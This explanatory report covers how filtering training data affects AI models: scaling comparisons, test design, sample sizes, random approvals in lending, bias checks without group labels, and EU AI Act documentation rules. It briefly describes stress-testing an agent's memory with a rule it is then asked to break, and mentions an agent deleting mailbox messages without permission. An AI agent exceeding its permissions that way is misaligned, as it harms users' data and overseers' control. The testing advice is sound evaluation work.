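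One possible reason is that a filtered corpus is smaller, so a model trained with a lot of compute has to reread the same text. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found its trend even when models read each document only once, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. Its researchers suggest that larger models can learn from text that is noisier but more varied. These results are about filters meant to improve ability, so they don't show that a large model would be safer with weapons research or abuse left in its training data.

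Comparing a pair of small models can also fail to show the effect of a safety filter, as happened when researchers tested the smaller protein models on predicting mutations.

Training pairs of at least three sizes is therefore better, because it shows how the difference changes with size. In an invented example, each size is four times the last, and the filtered model is 3 points better at the smallest size, 1.5 points better at the next, and level with the unfiltered model at the third. If the trend continues, the filter will make a model of the fourth size 1.5 points worse. The developer should repeat each pair with different random seeds, because two models trained on identical data can differ by a point or two. Both models in a pair should then get the safety training planned for the finished system, because that training can reverse which model does better, as with toxic text.

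### Finding test cases outside the filter

The paired models also need a test that contains what the filter removed. A test set that passed through the same filter can't show the loss, for a simple arithmetical reason. The error rate on any test is

overall error = Σ (share of each kind of case in the test × error on that kind)

If the filter removed every case of one kind, that kind's share is zero, so the model's error on it does not affect the total.

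Suppose 5% of real cases are of a rare kind that the filter mostly removes, and the model gets 60% of those wrong but only 2% of all others. Its true error rate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.9%. If the filter keeps only 2% of the rare cases but all of the others, the rare cases make up about 0.1% of the filtered test set, and the measured error rate is 2.1%.

The random sample set aside before filtering solves this problem if the developer did the filtering. If whoever recorded the data left the information out, the test cases have to come from elsewhere, such as another hospital, a different collection of documents, or new cases written by specialists. The test should also be independent of the filter's design, which was not entirely true of EleutherAI's biology test.

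A filter meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model needs two tests. One should check that the model lacks that knowledge, and the other that it still has the most closely related harmless knowledge. To test an agent's memory, the tester can give the agent a rule, let the harness shorten the history, and then request something that would break the rule.

### How many cases a test needs

If a model fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 cases, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model that passes all 300 therefore has a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test without failures is 3 ÷ *n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single failure among 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

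These limits apply to each group separately. A model that passes 300 cases drawn from the whole population could still fail often on a group with only one or two members among them. If a group makes up 0.5% of the data, a random sample must contain about 300 ÷ 0.005 = 60,000 items to include 300 of its members on average, and about 66,000 to include at least 300 with 95% probability. If the items come from filtered data that kept the group at half the rate of everyone else, the 60,000 doubles to about 120,000.

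Comparing two groups' failure rates takes more cases than showing that failures are rare. A tester needs about 430 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model is wrong 10% of the time for one group and 5% of the time for the other.

The calculations assume that the cases are independent. Three hundred near-identical pages from one website provide little more evidence than one page would. The calculations also assume that the tester finds the group's members by drawing items at random. If the records already show who belongs to the group, the tester can pick 300 members at random and skip the other 59,700 items.

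### Letting some rejected cases through

Tests before release use old cases, and the system keeps removing information once it is in use. For example, unless a lender approves a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, it learns nothing about whether they would repay.

The share doesn't have to be the same for everyone, as long as the lender records each applicant's chance of approval. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 were close to the threshold. It approves 10% of those 2,000 at random and 1% of the other 8,000. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

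| Refused applicants | Number refused | Approved at random | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All others | 8,000 | 80 | 24 | 30% |

The 280 random loans had a default rate of 15.7%, which understates the rate for all refused applicants because the lender approved a larger share of the safer ones. Each default in the first row represents 10 people and each in the second represents 100, so the estimate for the whole group is (20 × 10 + 24 × 100) ÷ 10,000 = 26%. With so few loans in the second row, the true figure could be about 8 percentage points higher or lower. The first row's estimate is more precise and may be more useful. If the lender makes money whenever fewer than 12% of borrowers default, it has probably been refusing some good customers.

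The lender has to pick the recipients of these loans at random. If loan officers choose them, they will pick people who seem reliable, and the lender will again learn only about a selected group. The lender can limit its losses by keeping the loans small, but it also has to consider the harm a default can do to borrowers.

In medicine, this may be safe in only one direction. A hospital could offer an extra test to a random sample of patients its model rates as low-risk, to find out how many illnesses the model misses, but it could not withhold intensive care from a random sample of pneumonia patients with asthma. A company that blocks harmful messages can send a random sample of the blocked ones to trained reviewers without delivering them. A tester can give an agent a copy of a mailbox, so that no real email is lost if the agent deletes messages without permission.

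### When the group labels are gone

A developer who deletes race or disability from the records to protect people's privacy can no longer compare the system's errors across those groups.

Guessing people's group from their names or postcodes tends to make the gap in error rates look smaller than it is. Suppose a model is wrong for 20% of one group and 5% of everyone else, a gap of 15 points. If only half of the people guessed to be in the group really belong to it, their error rate will be 12.5%, and the gap will seem about half its real size. Developers can also ask volunteers to state their group for a separate test set, but volunteers may differ from other people.

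European data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Since 27 July 2026, the EU's AI Act has had a new Article 4a that allows companies to use such data to detect and correct bias. The article comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act, and the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the date on which it took effect. It covers providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market, and sets six conditions:

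1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the purpose.
2. The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
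5. The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Those newly covered must meet the same conditions, and the processing must be strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. According to the National Law Review, European data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

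Read literally, the fourth condition prevents a company from sending the data to an outside auditor, so the auditor would have to supply the test and receive only the totals for each group. Under the fifth, the company may have to collect the data again to test a later version of the system. A company can't use Article 4a to recover labels it has already deleted, and the article doesn't require anyone to disclose their ethnicity.

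### What EU law requires developers to document

The AI Act's main rules on filtering are in Article 10, which applies to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the amended text. Providers must manage their training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose, which includes:

- documenting where the data came from and how they prepared it, including any cleaning
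- stating their assumptions about what the data measures
- examining the data for possible biases, especially where the system's outputs influence its future inputs, and taking measures to prevent or reduce them
- identifying gaps that prevent them from complying with the Act, and working out how to fill them

Article 10 requires the data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", including of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and as complete and free of errors as possible for that purpose. Its reference to outputs that influence inputs closely describes the lender's problem, but it doesn't require random approvals, set a sample size or maximum error for any group, or require anyone to store what a filter removed.

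| Rule | Who or what it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, data governance | High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, data governance | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 4a, sensitive data for bias checks | Providers and users of AI systems | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 53, public summary | General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
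| Article 53, public summary | General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |

The omnibus law set the two dates for Article 10. A system on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as large language models. Providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. They must also keep technical documentation, which includes their methods of cleaning and filtering data, and give it to the authorities on request. Providers of open-source models must still publish the summary, but they don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risks.

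The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to disclose little about filtering. They must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, for example with keywords or classifiers. This requirement doesn't cover "data selection practices", such as filters meant to make a model more capable. However, a provider that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its general approach to choosing that part.

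An outsider can't calculate keep rates from the summary either. Providers report the size of their data after processing, not before, and only within broad ranges. The highest range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which would cover Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens and also a corpus several times larger. Providers must list the websites that supplied the most text, but not the pages they removed from those sites. They also don't have to cover documents that a finished system retrieves while it is working, unless the model learns from them. The European Commission says it left out details of how providers curate their data because it wanted to protect trade secrets, but providers may disclose more.

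Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the Commission published the template. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
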